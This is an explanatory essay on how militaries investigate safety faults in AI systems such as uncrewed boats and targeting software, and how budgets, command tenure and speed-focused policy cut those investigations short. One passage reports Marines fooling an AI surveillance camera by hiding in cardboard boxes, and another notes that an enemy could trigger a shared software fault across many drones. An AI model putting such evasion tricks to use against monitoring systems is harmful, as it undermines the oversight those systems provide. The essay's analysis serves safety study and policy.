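# Investigating safety faults in military AI under budget and command pressure

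## Who investigates, who pays and who commands

Armed forces investigate accidents with their own equipment, and much the same rules apply to military AI, which includes boats and aircraft that steer themselves and software that picks out targets in imagery. These systems are harder to investigate than older equipment because part of their behaviour comes from training on data, so engineers cannot always find the cause of a dangerous act by reading the code. Investigators need specialists, test time and often the system itself, and the officials who control these usually want them for other work.

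Suppose a navy is testing an uncrewed boat. On the fourth day it swerves towards a crewed launch, whose coxswain turns hard to avoid it, and the two pass a few metres apart. Nobody is hurt. The engineers who built the steering software ask for eight weeks to find out why the boat swerved. The commander wants to use it in an exercise in three weeks.

### The parties and their powers

The engineers work for the contractor, the company that built the boat. It holds the code and the training data, and employs most of the people who can understand them. It cannot order the boat out of the water, but it can decline work that its contract does not cover. The programme office owns that contract, buys and maintains the boat, and is responsible for its cost and schedule. If the eight weeks happen, this office will probably pay for them. It can also refuse, or pay only for a quick software change.

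A technical authority, the engineer or office empowered to certify that the boat meets its safety requirements, can refuse to do so. In this case it has no money to offer the engineers, and a senior official may still sign a risk acceptance and send the boat to sea with the hazard known. The operational testers, who try out equipment with typical users in realistic conditions, can report that the boat is unfit for service, but a bad report does not bring funding to find out why. The service safety centre collects accident reports from across the navy and shares their lessons. It can press for an inquiry, but it does not own the boat.

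The commander controls the boat, while the budget office and the legislature control the money. The commander can tie the boat up, restrict what it does or sail it as planned, and can refuse to lend it to the engineers. Boats are often scarce. The U.S. Navy keeps its small uncrewed boats in two squadrons for testing and experimentation, so a diagnosis and an exercise may well compete for the same few boats. The budget office can decline to move money from another purpose. The legislature grants the money and can attach conditions to it. It can also call officials to explain themselves, but usually does so long after the three weeks have passed.

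In the United States, written rules give several of these parties a fixed role in an inquiry. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction for all the services that the department still listed as in force in September 2026. When equipment played a part in a serious accident, the report must include the programme office's own analysis of the contributing hazards, so the office with the most to lose on cost and schedule writes part of the technical record. Combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or for a global task, endorse other organisations' reports on serious accidents in their commands, which in this instruction means proposing additions, deletions or changes to the causes and recommendations.

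The contractor and the legislature have less access to protected safety material. A contractor may read it only for a stated safety purpose and under a non-disclosure agreement, and may not see confidential witness statements unless it is working directly for the investigation. The engineers best placed to interpret the boat's logs may therefore never read what its operator told the investigators. In Congress, the chairman or senior minority member of an armed services committee can personally request a briefing and look at the requested parts of a protected report during the briefing. Neither may share the contents, even with other members.

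The Department of Defense also specifies who pays when an accident involves more than one service or agency. Each pays for its own investigators' travel. The one that convened the investigation pays for special equipment and consultants, and the one that owns the laboratory pays to analyze a suspect part. The rules don't create a common fund, so a longer investigation takes money that the services or agencies involved had planned to spend on other things.

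### Faults, mishaps and near misses

A safety fault is a property of a system that can cause unintended harm. It may lie in the code, learned behaviour, interface or conditions of use. A mishap is an unplanned event that injures people or damages property. Military rules classify mishaps by severity. In a near miss, the fault appears but chance or a person prevents the harm, as the coxswain did.

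The same fault can produce either event, but the American rules treat the two very differently. The Department of Defense first asks whether anyone was killed, injured or made ill, or whether any property was damaged. If not, the event is not a mishap, and the procedure ends with advice to consider treating it as a near miss under the service's own guidance. All but the least serious mishaps require a safety investigation. The instruction doesn't require one for the swerving boat, so the engineers have to persuade others to give them their eight weeks.

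Investigators have a harder task if the fault is in a learned component, which is software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. Such a component can work well on familiar inputs and still be fooled by an obvious trick. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how U.S. Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. There was no faulty rule to correct, because nobody had written one saying that cardboard boxes are harmless.

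Diagnosis is the technical work of finding which fault caused an event and under what conditions it will do so again. Repair changes the system and can be done without a diagnosis. For example, the contractor could add a rule tomorrow that keeps the boat two hundred metres from any crewed vessel. That might stop the swerving, or the same fault might make the boat swerve towards a pier. Repairs to learned components can also cause new problems. Steckler describes what researchers call a "seesaw effect", in which self-driving vehicles trained on crash data learned evasive manoeuvres so violent that they crashed more often.

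Blame concerns who failed in a duty, and an institution can settle that while the technical cause is still unresolved. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* that the Navy at first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American civil accident investigator, concluded that the design of the touch-screen steering controls had made the crew's errors more likely, a problem that replacing the officers did not fix.

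### Two inquiries into one event

Under American rules, separate safety and legal investigations keep diagnosis apart from blame. The safety investigation's only purpose is to prevent further mishaps. The legal investigation collects the facts and preserves evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims, discipline and public disclosure. In the Navy and Marine Corps, the legal investigation is often a command inquiry under the Judge Advocate General's manual. According to the Semper Admin Portal, a guide to Marine Corps administration, this inquiry runs alongside the safety investigation. The Department of Defense bars anyone who conducts the safety investigation from conducting the legal investigation into the same mishap.

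Not every mishap gets both a safety investigation and a legal one. A legal investigation is required when someone expects litigation or disciplinary action, when public interest is likely to be high, or when an aircraft or spacecraft is lost. Friendly fire always requires both.

The separation exists to encourage people to talk. A sailor who pressed the wrong button, or a programmer who skipped a test, has a strong reason to keep quiet in front of someone who can punish them. Safety investigators may therefore promise witnesses confidentiality after mishaps with aircraft or other complex systems. The services may not use what a witness says under that promise for discipline or to settle liability, and they may not release it to the public.

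The investigator must make the promise explicitly and on the record, and only to a witness who needs it to speak frankly. It covers only what the witness tells the safety investigator, so if the witness repeats the story to the legal inquiry, that second account is not protected. In a criminal trial, a judge may also decide that fairness to the accused requires disclosing part of the protected material.

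Commanders, like engineers, want frank testimony, in their case because it helps them resume normal operations sooner. Segura points out in *How Privileged Safety Information Safeguards Mission Readiness*, written for the Air Force Safety Center, that a mishap may disrupt operations until investigators have found the cause and somebody has a plan to prevent a repeat. A witness who talks in the first few days can save the commander weeks of disruption.

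The arrangement limits what outsiders can learn. The protection covers testimony and the investigators' analysis, including their conclusions about causes and their recommendations. The public may learn from the legal inquiry what happened and who was on watch, but the safety analysis stays inside the services unless a safety centre removes the identifying details and releases it. Findings on mishaps more than thirty years old are easier to publish, which is one reason the public record leans towards old equipment.

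Britain also separates safety investigation from discipline. Its defence authorities convene a service inquiry under the Armed Forces Act 2006 to establish what happened and recommend how to prevent a repeat. The inquiry does not assign blame, and misconduct goes through separate channels. The Ministry of Defence publishes many of the reports, so outsiders have a better chance of reading a British finding on causes than an American one.

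### Why diagnosis has no fixed price

The engineers' request for eight weeks is a guess, because they do not yet know whether they can make the boat swerve again. Until they can, every explanation is untested. They may finish early if it swerves on the second attempt under the same sun and sea. If it never does, they have to check sensors, software, radio links and operator commands one at a time, even though any of these may matter only in combination with another.

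The case of the USS *Vincennes* shows that specialists can still be proposing new causes years after an accident, even when the ship is intact and the missiles' flight is on record. In 1988 this American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. The official inquiry attributed the error mainly to stress and other human factors. Ding relates that, according to a naval officer's 1992 thesis, the computer had probably given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so the crew may have been reading the wrong plane's altitude. The crew may also have mistaken a falling range for a falling altitude. The display had no indicator of climb or descent that could have corrected them, although an engineer at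 the manufacturer had argued for one in the 1970s.

An investigation can also widen beyond its original question. After Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army Research Laboratory set out to study how alert the operators had been, but ended up reviewing twenty years of the system's development.

A repair is visibly finished once the changed software passes a test, but a diagnosis is finished only when the explanation predicts when the fault will return, and no one can know in advance how long that work will take. When engineers ask for eight weeks to investigate, the commander cannot tell whether they will finish in that time or ask for eight more, and very often the engineers cannot tell either.

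### The evidence on AI, and the older cases

Public evidence about faults in military AI is thin. Two of the better-documented events are accidents with American naval drone boats in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, off California, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called for help to rescue him, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. In July a drone boat from a rival firm, Saronic, stalled during another test. While officials were working on its software glitch, a BlackSea boat struck the idle vessel and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters account in The Japan Times (2025).

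There is very little public information on the causes. Reuters cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Dawn printed the same report. The Maritime Executive adds that a person inadvertently sent the towed boat a command. Taiwan News noted that the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of such events, opened its entry on the June accident a year after it happened and gives the same explanation. These accounts of the causes therefore rest largely on one anonymous person, and none establishes whether a learned component was at fault.

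Military AI is spreading. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that a language model then raised it to 5,000. Errors in processing targets leave no wreckage to examine. Drones, by contrast, still depend heavily on human pilots, so an investigator will often have to separate the machine's part in an accident from the operator's.

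With so little evidence available, investigators have to look at older automated weapons, an approach for which Ding makes the fullest case. He argues that studies of military accidents concentrate on the crew and the last few minutes, whereas many of the decisions that matter for safety come years earlier, when officials and contractors settle what the software must do. American forces have mostly bought software using the waterfall model, a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing. The people who will use the software try it out near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. As a result, confusing displays and known problems remain, and hidden weaknesses go unnoticed.

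His clearest example of a known problem is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had found the error and written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An AI system can fail in the same way, since its makers also have to guess how the forces will use it.

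Ding acknowledges the limits of the comparison. AI differs from older software in many respects. His cases are all American because he lacked access to archives and witnesses elsewhere, and several causes overlap in each case. His one successful case, the planning software that the Air Force corrected within twelve hours during the 2021 Kabul evacuation, covers a single mission. The records are also lopsided because military boards of inquiry, usually made up of operators, tend to avoid examining the design process and the senior officials behind it. The official *Vincennes* report mentions the captain more than seventy times but never mentions the company that developed the Aegis system.

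The comparison is strongest on how people and institutions behave, because contractors, programme offices and commanders have much the same interests whether the software was trained or written by hand. It is weak on technique, because the Dhahran fault was an arithmetic error that a programmer could find and correct, and a learned component may contain no such error. Crewed aircraft and ships also differ from uncrewed systems in that surviving crew members can describe what they saw and why they acted. With an uncrewed boat, investigators have only its data, the memories of whoever was watching it and whatever the contractor can reconstruct.

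## Why funders and commanders cut investigations short

The cost of an investigation is certain and comes out of a single budget within weeks. The benefit is an accident avoided, perhaps years later and under another commander. An official who refuses to fund one may therefore be acting sensibly by the standards that superiors apply, even if the armed service as a whole is worse off.

To use invented figures, suppose that diagnosing the swerving boat's fault would take eight weeks and cost $2 million, and that the fault, if it isn't fixed, has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $30 million accident. The expected loss over ten years in service is $6 million, three times the cost of the diagnosis. But the expected loss during a commander's two-year posting is only $1.2 million, so a commander who considered only that period would refuse the diagnosis.

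### What each party stands to lose

American officers commonly hold a command for about two years. Their superiors judge them partly on readiness, meaning the share of a force that is available for its missions and has the equipment and training for them. Tying up a boat for an eight-week investigation lowers that share at once, and the commander also misses any exercise planned for those weeks. An accident three years later goes on a successor's record. Commanders have a strong reason to prevent an accident they expect during their own command, since they can lose their post over it, as the top officers of the *John S. McCain* did. Their willingness to continue an investigation therefore depends heavily on how likely they think such an accident is.

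An eight-week delay appears in the programme office's next cost and schedule report, which doesn't record avoided accidents. The investigation could also reveal an expensive problem. If the engineers trace the swerve to how the company trained the steering software, every boat with that software has the fault, and the office must explain why it bought them. The office can avoid having to explain the purchase by accepting a quick software change instead of continuing the investigation.

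A contractor's willingness to keep investigating depends on its contract. Many contracts pay at milestones, such as the delivery of a tested boat, so an open safety question delays payment. Under a fixed-price contract, every hour of diagnosis also reduces profit. Under a contract that reimburses costs, those hours bring in revenue, so the company may be happy to continue.

American liability law encourages companies to disclose dangers they know of but gives them little reason to look for others. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash, the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. A company is protected only if it shows that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the company warned the government of any dangers that it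 knew about and the government did not. Telling the navy about the swerve therefore strengthens the company's defence, but if the company never finds out why the boat swerved, it has less to warn about and creates fewer documents that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

### A fault with no obvious payer

Congress divides American defence money into separate appropriations, and officials may spend each only on its designated purpose. Research, development, test and evaluation money pays to create a system or substantially improve it, and officials generally have two years to commit it. Procurement money buys the finished product and usually lasts three years. Operation and maintenance money pays for fuel, training and repairs, and lasts one year.

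While the boat is in development, its development money can pay for the diagnosis. Once the boat is in regular service, it is harder to decide which account should pay. Correcting a defect in fielded software usually counts as maintenance, and improving its performance counts as development, but retraining a learned component may do both. The choice of account depends on whether the boat needs a small correction or a new version, and nobody knows that until the engineers find the cause. Until then, the manager of each account can argue in good faith that the other should pay. By the time the boat is in service, the development team may have spent its money or moved on to the next model, and if the maintenance account pays for engineers, the commander has less to spend on fuel.

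Officials cannot just choose the more convenient budget account, because spending money on the wrong purpose can breach federal law. Moving larger sums between accounts requires approval from congressional committees, which may take longer than the investigation. In fiscal 2021 Congress began letting a small group of software programmes pay for development, purchase and maintenance from one budget line, so those programmes no longer have to argue over which of these accounts should pay.

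Another source of money may open soon. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wants each executive in charge of a portfolio of programmes to set aside an "Innovation Insertion Increment" from the fiscal 2028 budget onwards. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, this will cover software increments, component swaps and similar upgrades. It might pay for a new version of the steering software, but its purpose is to add capability quickly, so a request to study an old failure would compete with every proposed improvement.

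### How organisations drift towards an accident

Incentives like these usually make work less safe through many small decisions rather than an outright decision to be unsafe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models an organisation's daily work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers press for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures push the organisation towards the safety boundary without anyone intending it.

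People can come close to that boundary without noticing, because well-designed systems have several layers of defence. When someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation had each economised in ways that looked reasonable to them, and none could see how much the others had done the same. He argued that in such cases, if one trigger had been missing, another would very likely have set off the accident later. If he is right, a quick repair that removes only the trigger leaves most of the danger.

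Diagnosis is one of these layers, and if a commander skips it, the boat will sail the next morning exactly as before. Diagnosis also shows people where the boundary lies. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and an organisation that does not investigate its near misses has lost part of that channel. He doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people under pressure tend to use them up. He preferred to make the limits explicit, partly because people can work efficiently close to a limit they know. This gives a commander a practical reason to pay for the diagnosis. If the engineers find that the boat swerves only when the sun is low, the navy can use it freely for the rest of the day.

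Rasmussen's model does not measure how close an organisation is to the boundary or predict when it will cross it. He also based the model mainly on companies in competitive markets. A navy cannot go bankrupt, but its programmes can lose their funding, and their managers feel much the same pressure as managers in those companies.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people near the boundary may sincerely believe they are safe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather, and hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Most of the managers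 had followed NASA's procedures, and the contractor's engineers had taken part in the earlier judgements, so she rejected the popular account that managers had knowingly risked lives.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, urged NASA to postpone because of the cold. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* records the reply of Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" The boat's commander might make the same complaint about eight weeks that could become sixteen. The engineers also had to argue for a delay when earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals. Foam strikes had similarly become familiar at NASA before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. An organisation can come to accept unfinished investigations in the same way, because each one that isn't followed by an accident makes the next easier to stop.

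### Why a near miss can reassure

Experiments suggest that the boat's near miss may make its commander less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near miss, depending on the version of the story. Ratings after a near miss were about as high as after a success, and differed significantly from those after a failure. Participants were largely judging the outcome, although it was partly due to luck.

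In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley examined what people do next. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. They also used a simulation in which students entered daily operations, consulted estimates of wheel damage and received payoffs. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who did not.

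Dillon and Tinsley found that participants who learned that a system had survived several scares felt safer without necessarily lowering the statistical probability of disaster. They considered whether participants had reasonably revised that probability in light of the new evidence, and concluded that this did not account for the result. A commander might therefore accept the engineers' figure of 2 per cent a year and still feel that one harmless swerve has shown the boat to be safe, and repeating the figure may not change that feeling.

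How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to affect how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, using situations such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. The paper found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, a finding Schneier highlighted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). An engineer who wants eight weeks to investigate should probably open with how close the boat came to the launch and how small a change would have led to a different outcome.

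Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, from real spacecraft run by an organisation with expert staff. Researchers reviewed in-flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA was better at recognising near misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, and leaders who talk about safety may also differ from others in other ways.

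None of these experiments used military commanders, and they fit the boat case imperfectly. Tinsley and colleagues limited their definition to good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues, but the coxswain's turn was partly skill. A commander might take even more comfort from that, reasoning that a trained crew can cope, or might notice that the next launch could have a slower coxswain. The experiments don't show which reaction is more likely.

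### Savings targets and the Nimrod

Britain has examined this kind of pressure in unusual detail. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. According to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, but they saved photographs and crucial recording equipment. The government later appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

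In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how savings targets affected the work of keeping the Nimrod aircraft safe. The Ministry of Defence had to absorb a 3 per cent budget cut between 2000 and 2003 and an assumed efficiency saving of 3 per cent a year until 2004. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the Nimrod, also aimed to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for the aircraft, which were about thirty years old and had to fly longer than planned because their replacement was late.

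In 1998 an airworthiness team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety had warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was attempting its usual level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. The team asked for "highly attentive" management. Its concerns were dismissed in the record of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The inspectorate and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF both disappeared in the reorganisations that followed.

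The missing work was largely investigative. Nobody tracked trends in leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot duct, so both omissions were relevant to the fire. The project team's safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft's risks were known and controlled, did not identify the danger. The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of senior supervision above him. Haddon-Cave criticised him personally, but also found that cuts and reorganisation had distracted him and were a significant causal factor in the loss. A former senior officer told the Review that airworthiness had once come first, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

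Some critics think Haddon-Cave began his account too late. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a self-published dissent, claims that the airworthiness budget was cut by 28 per cent three times in a row from 1991, and that the later 20 per cent savings had little or no effect on airworthiness. If this is right, much of the blame shifts to earlier officials, but the damage still came from cuts to safety funding.

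The Nimrod case is good evidence of how institutions could neglect safety faults in military AI, because officials with a savings target let safety analysis lapse over several years without any one person ordering it to stop. The technical comparison is weaker because engineers already knew how to track leaks and study ducts, so a budget office had less reason to doubt that the work would produce an answer than it has with a learned component. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after the Review, but an independent regulator does not by itself provide money for diagnosis.

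### The American AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a strategy memorandum that makes speed a measure of success for American military AI (Department of War, 2026). It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", ranging from swarms and battle-management software to office tools, and requires monthly progress reports on them. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

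The memorandum does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, and in that sense the boat's swerve is a case of imperfect alignment. Hegseth may also have meant agreement among the department's many offices. Whichever he meant, a programme manager who wants to resume operations can quote the sentence to an engineer who wants more time.

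The memorandum's practical instructions are likely to matter more. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must set measures of deployment speed and operational cycle time for the seven projects. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how much these systems contribute to missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. A manager who withdraws a system for eight weeks therefore slows its deployment, reduces its use and may weaken its claim to next year's funding. The memorandum gives no credit for finding the cause of a fault. A manager could try to count a diagnosis as learning, since Hegseth wants "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement", but would have to persuade others that an explanation counts as much as a new release.

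A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memorandum's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapon programmes, because Congress has written it into law, but many AI projects are too small to fall under that law. The memorandum does not mention accident investigations, but the rules on investigating near misses come mostly from the services rather than from statute.

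Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in buying them. The rule is meant for general-purpose models from AI companies and would probably not apply to a boat's steering software. With those models, engineers who spend eight weeks investigating a fault may finish after the department has replaced the model. The new model may still have the fault, but without a diagnosis nobody knows which test would reveal it. Officials can then argue after every release that the old problem is out of date.

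Holland & Knight expects the board and related changes to shorten the timelines for testing, authorisation, and cutting back or ending underperforming projects. The firm also expects tension between the department's contract terms and the safety guardrails common in commercial AI, because the memorandum requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model.

Legal critics object that the memorandum treats oversight and speed as a trade-off, so that controls which once applied to every programme become exceptions to negotiate. The "any lawful use" clause leaves the government to manage risks that a vendor's own restrictions might have covered. Contracting officers must also judge whether a model is "objective", with no method for doing so. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that would have to make these judgements. This last objection matters most for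 safety faults, even to someone who likes the strategy, because a board that waives a test needs people who know what the test would have caught. The criticism is still a forecast, since it does not rest on a case in which the board stopped a diagnosis.

### When speed is a good reason

Commanders and funders have good arguments for ending an investigation sooner. Some of these arguments justify leaving part of the work undone, but others justify only doing the same work faster, with more people, money or boats.

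Taking a system out of service can also endanger people. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the United States wanted autonomous mine-seeking in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If drone boats do not look for the mines, crewed vessels may have to. A commander can reasonably accept a small risk of a swerve to avoid a larger risk of an explosion. This is a good reason to return the boat to service early, but it justifies cutting the diagnosis short only if the mission needs the same boat or people that the engineers need. Otherwise the mission and the diagnosis can continue together, as when American forces flew the V-22 Osprey under restrictions while engineers were still working on its gearbox. An exercise in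 three weeks is a weaker reason, because the navy can hold it with fewer boats.

Delay may also help an adversary. Michael told the senators that the United States had a lead of six to twelve months over China in AI. If many programmes stopped for eight weeks after every odd event, the country could lose much of that lead. The department has asked Congress to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, so many systems could be involved.

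That scale also strengthens the case for diagnosing faults, because thousands of drones with the same software share the same faults, and an enemy who discovers one fault can trigger it in all of them. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said that the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace that its directive on autonomous weapons was never designed for. Michael agreed that the directive needed updating. Competition with China over several years is therefore a reason to give the engineers more staff and priority on test ranges. It is a reason to end an investigation early only if fighting is so close that the findings would come too late to use.

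Supporters of early fielding rightly add that real use reveals faults that laboratories miss, particularly in learned components. The Marines in cardboard boxes found a weakness that an ordinary test might not have covered. Hegseth's memorandum calls for feedback from operators within days. If engineers cannot make the boat swerve again in trials, they may learn more from a month of closely recorded operation than from another month at the test site. This is a reason to move the investigation into the field, but that works only if the boat keeps detailed logs and somebody has the time and money to study them. The timing error at Dhahran, which was known but uncorrected, shows the danger of finding a fault without fixing it.

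Engineers can also have reasons to prolong an investigation. Their employer may earn more from a longer one. They may find the problem fascinating, or fear being blamed if they close the case and the boat swerves again. The technical authority has a similar bias, because it is held responsible for a system it wrongly certified but seldom for the missions lost while it waited. None of this shows that a particular request is padded. A commander who suspects padding can ask an engineer from outside the company to review the plan and its price, which may also make the work faster. The commander can also ask what the navy would do differently after each possible result of the next test, and has good grounds to stop testing if every result would lead to the same decision about the boat.

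## Getting a fault reported and its evidence kept

Many faults never reach a commander who could decide whether to investigate them, because nobody has to report them. American forces decide what to investigate mainly by how much damage an event caused. This works reasonably well for crashes but badly for software, because the same error can wreck an aircraft on one flight and do no visible harm on another.

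### Mishap classes and the small-drone exception

The Naval Safety Command, the safety centre for the Navy and Marine Corps, publishes the current thresholds for classifying events, which took effect on 1 October 2019. An event's class depends on its cost or its injuries, whichever puts it in the more serious class.

| Class | Property damage | Death or injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
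| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | Injury that costs time off work after the day or shift it happened |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
| E | Less than $25,000 | Any lesser injury |

The Class A threshold rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 and to $2 million in October 2009. The Department of Defense (2009) attributed the first increase to the rising cost of military systems. A $1.5 million accident that was Class A in 2008 would be Class B today. The adjustment makes sense for jets and ships, whose prices keep climbing, but drones are getting cheaper, so more and more of the equipment that runs autonomous software falls into the lowest classes.

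A destroyed aircraft is a Class A mishap whatever it cost, unless it is a drone in Groups 1 to 3. American forces sort drones into five groups, largely by weight. Groups 1 and 2 go up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and Group 3 up to about 1,320 pounds (600 kg). For these drones, only the cost and any injuries determine the class, so the loss of a $1 million Group 3 drone is Class B and the loss of a $3,000 Group 1 drone is Class E. The exception spares the services a major inquiry every time a small drone crashes. But a drone's price does not indicate how dangerous its software would be in a larger machine.

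The class also affects who learns of the event. The Department of Defense requires the services to send new mishap data to a central system within five working days, and to use past safety data when they develop new equipment. If an event does not count as a mishap, its lessons may never reach the people designing that equipment.

### Drones as consumables

In July 2025 Hegseth signed the memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), which calls for low-cost, expendable drones in every squad by the end of 2026. Units now account for Group 1 and 2 drones as "consumable commodities", much like artillery shells, instead of as durable property.

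Under the old policy, a soldier who lost a small drone, even in combat, often faced a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL) and could have their pay docked, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* (2025). Some units left their drones unused to avoid this, and soldiers nicknamed one model the "flying FLIPL". An Army logistics officer told Breaking Defense that a single investigation could take $8,000 to $9,000 of a sergeant's time, more than some of the drones cost.

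The memorandum changes property accounting but not the mishap classes. A property inquiry determines who should pay for the drone, so ending these inquiries deprives engineers of little technical analysis. It does deprive them of a record that the drone was lost. If forty units each lose a drone to the same software error and draw another from stores, nobody may notice the pattern.

The memorandum also calls for a buying strategy that lets frontline personnel modify drones within 24 hours. That helps soldiers keep up with enemy jamming, but two drones of the same model may soon be running different software, and an investigator cannot compare their crashes unless somebody recorded the versions. Hegseth also ordered Groups 1 and 2 removed from the joint minimum training standards. Investigators can no longer assume that every operator had the same basic training, so they will find it harder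 to tell an operator's mistake from a machine fault.

### One fault, three outcomes

Suppose three systems use the same image-recognition software, which sometimes mistakes a long shadow for a solid object when the sun is low. A $3,000 scout drone swerves to avoid a shadow and hits a tree. A $20 million drone in Group 5, the heaviest group, swerves the same way on its landing approach and crashes into a hillside. In a command post, the software labels a water tank and its shadow as a missile launcher. The label reaches a strike list before an officer compares it with an older photograph and removes it.

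Only the large drone is certain to get a full inquiry, because its loss is a Class A mishap and requires both a safety investigation and a legal one. Engineers will probably get the wreckage, the recordings and some money.

The scout drone's crash is Class E, the least serious class, and does not require a safety investigation. Since July 2025, such a crash has also been unlikely to lead to a property inquiry. The unit may note the loss and fly another drone the same afternoon.

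The false missile launcher is a near miss, like the boat's swerve, so any inquiry depends on the officer reporting it. Yet of the three errors, it came closest to killing someone. If it happened before the scout crashed, the navy or army that ignored it also missed its cheapest chance to save the $20 million aircraft.

### The drone boats and the paused contract

The two American drone-boat accidents of summer 2025 caused damage, or at least a capsizing, but their mishap class is not public. The captain who went into the water declined medical attention. Reuters, in a report carried by TRT World, reported that such boats cost up to a few million dollars each, so the July collision could fall in almost any class depending on the repair bill.

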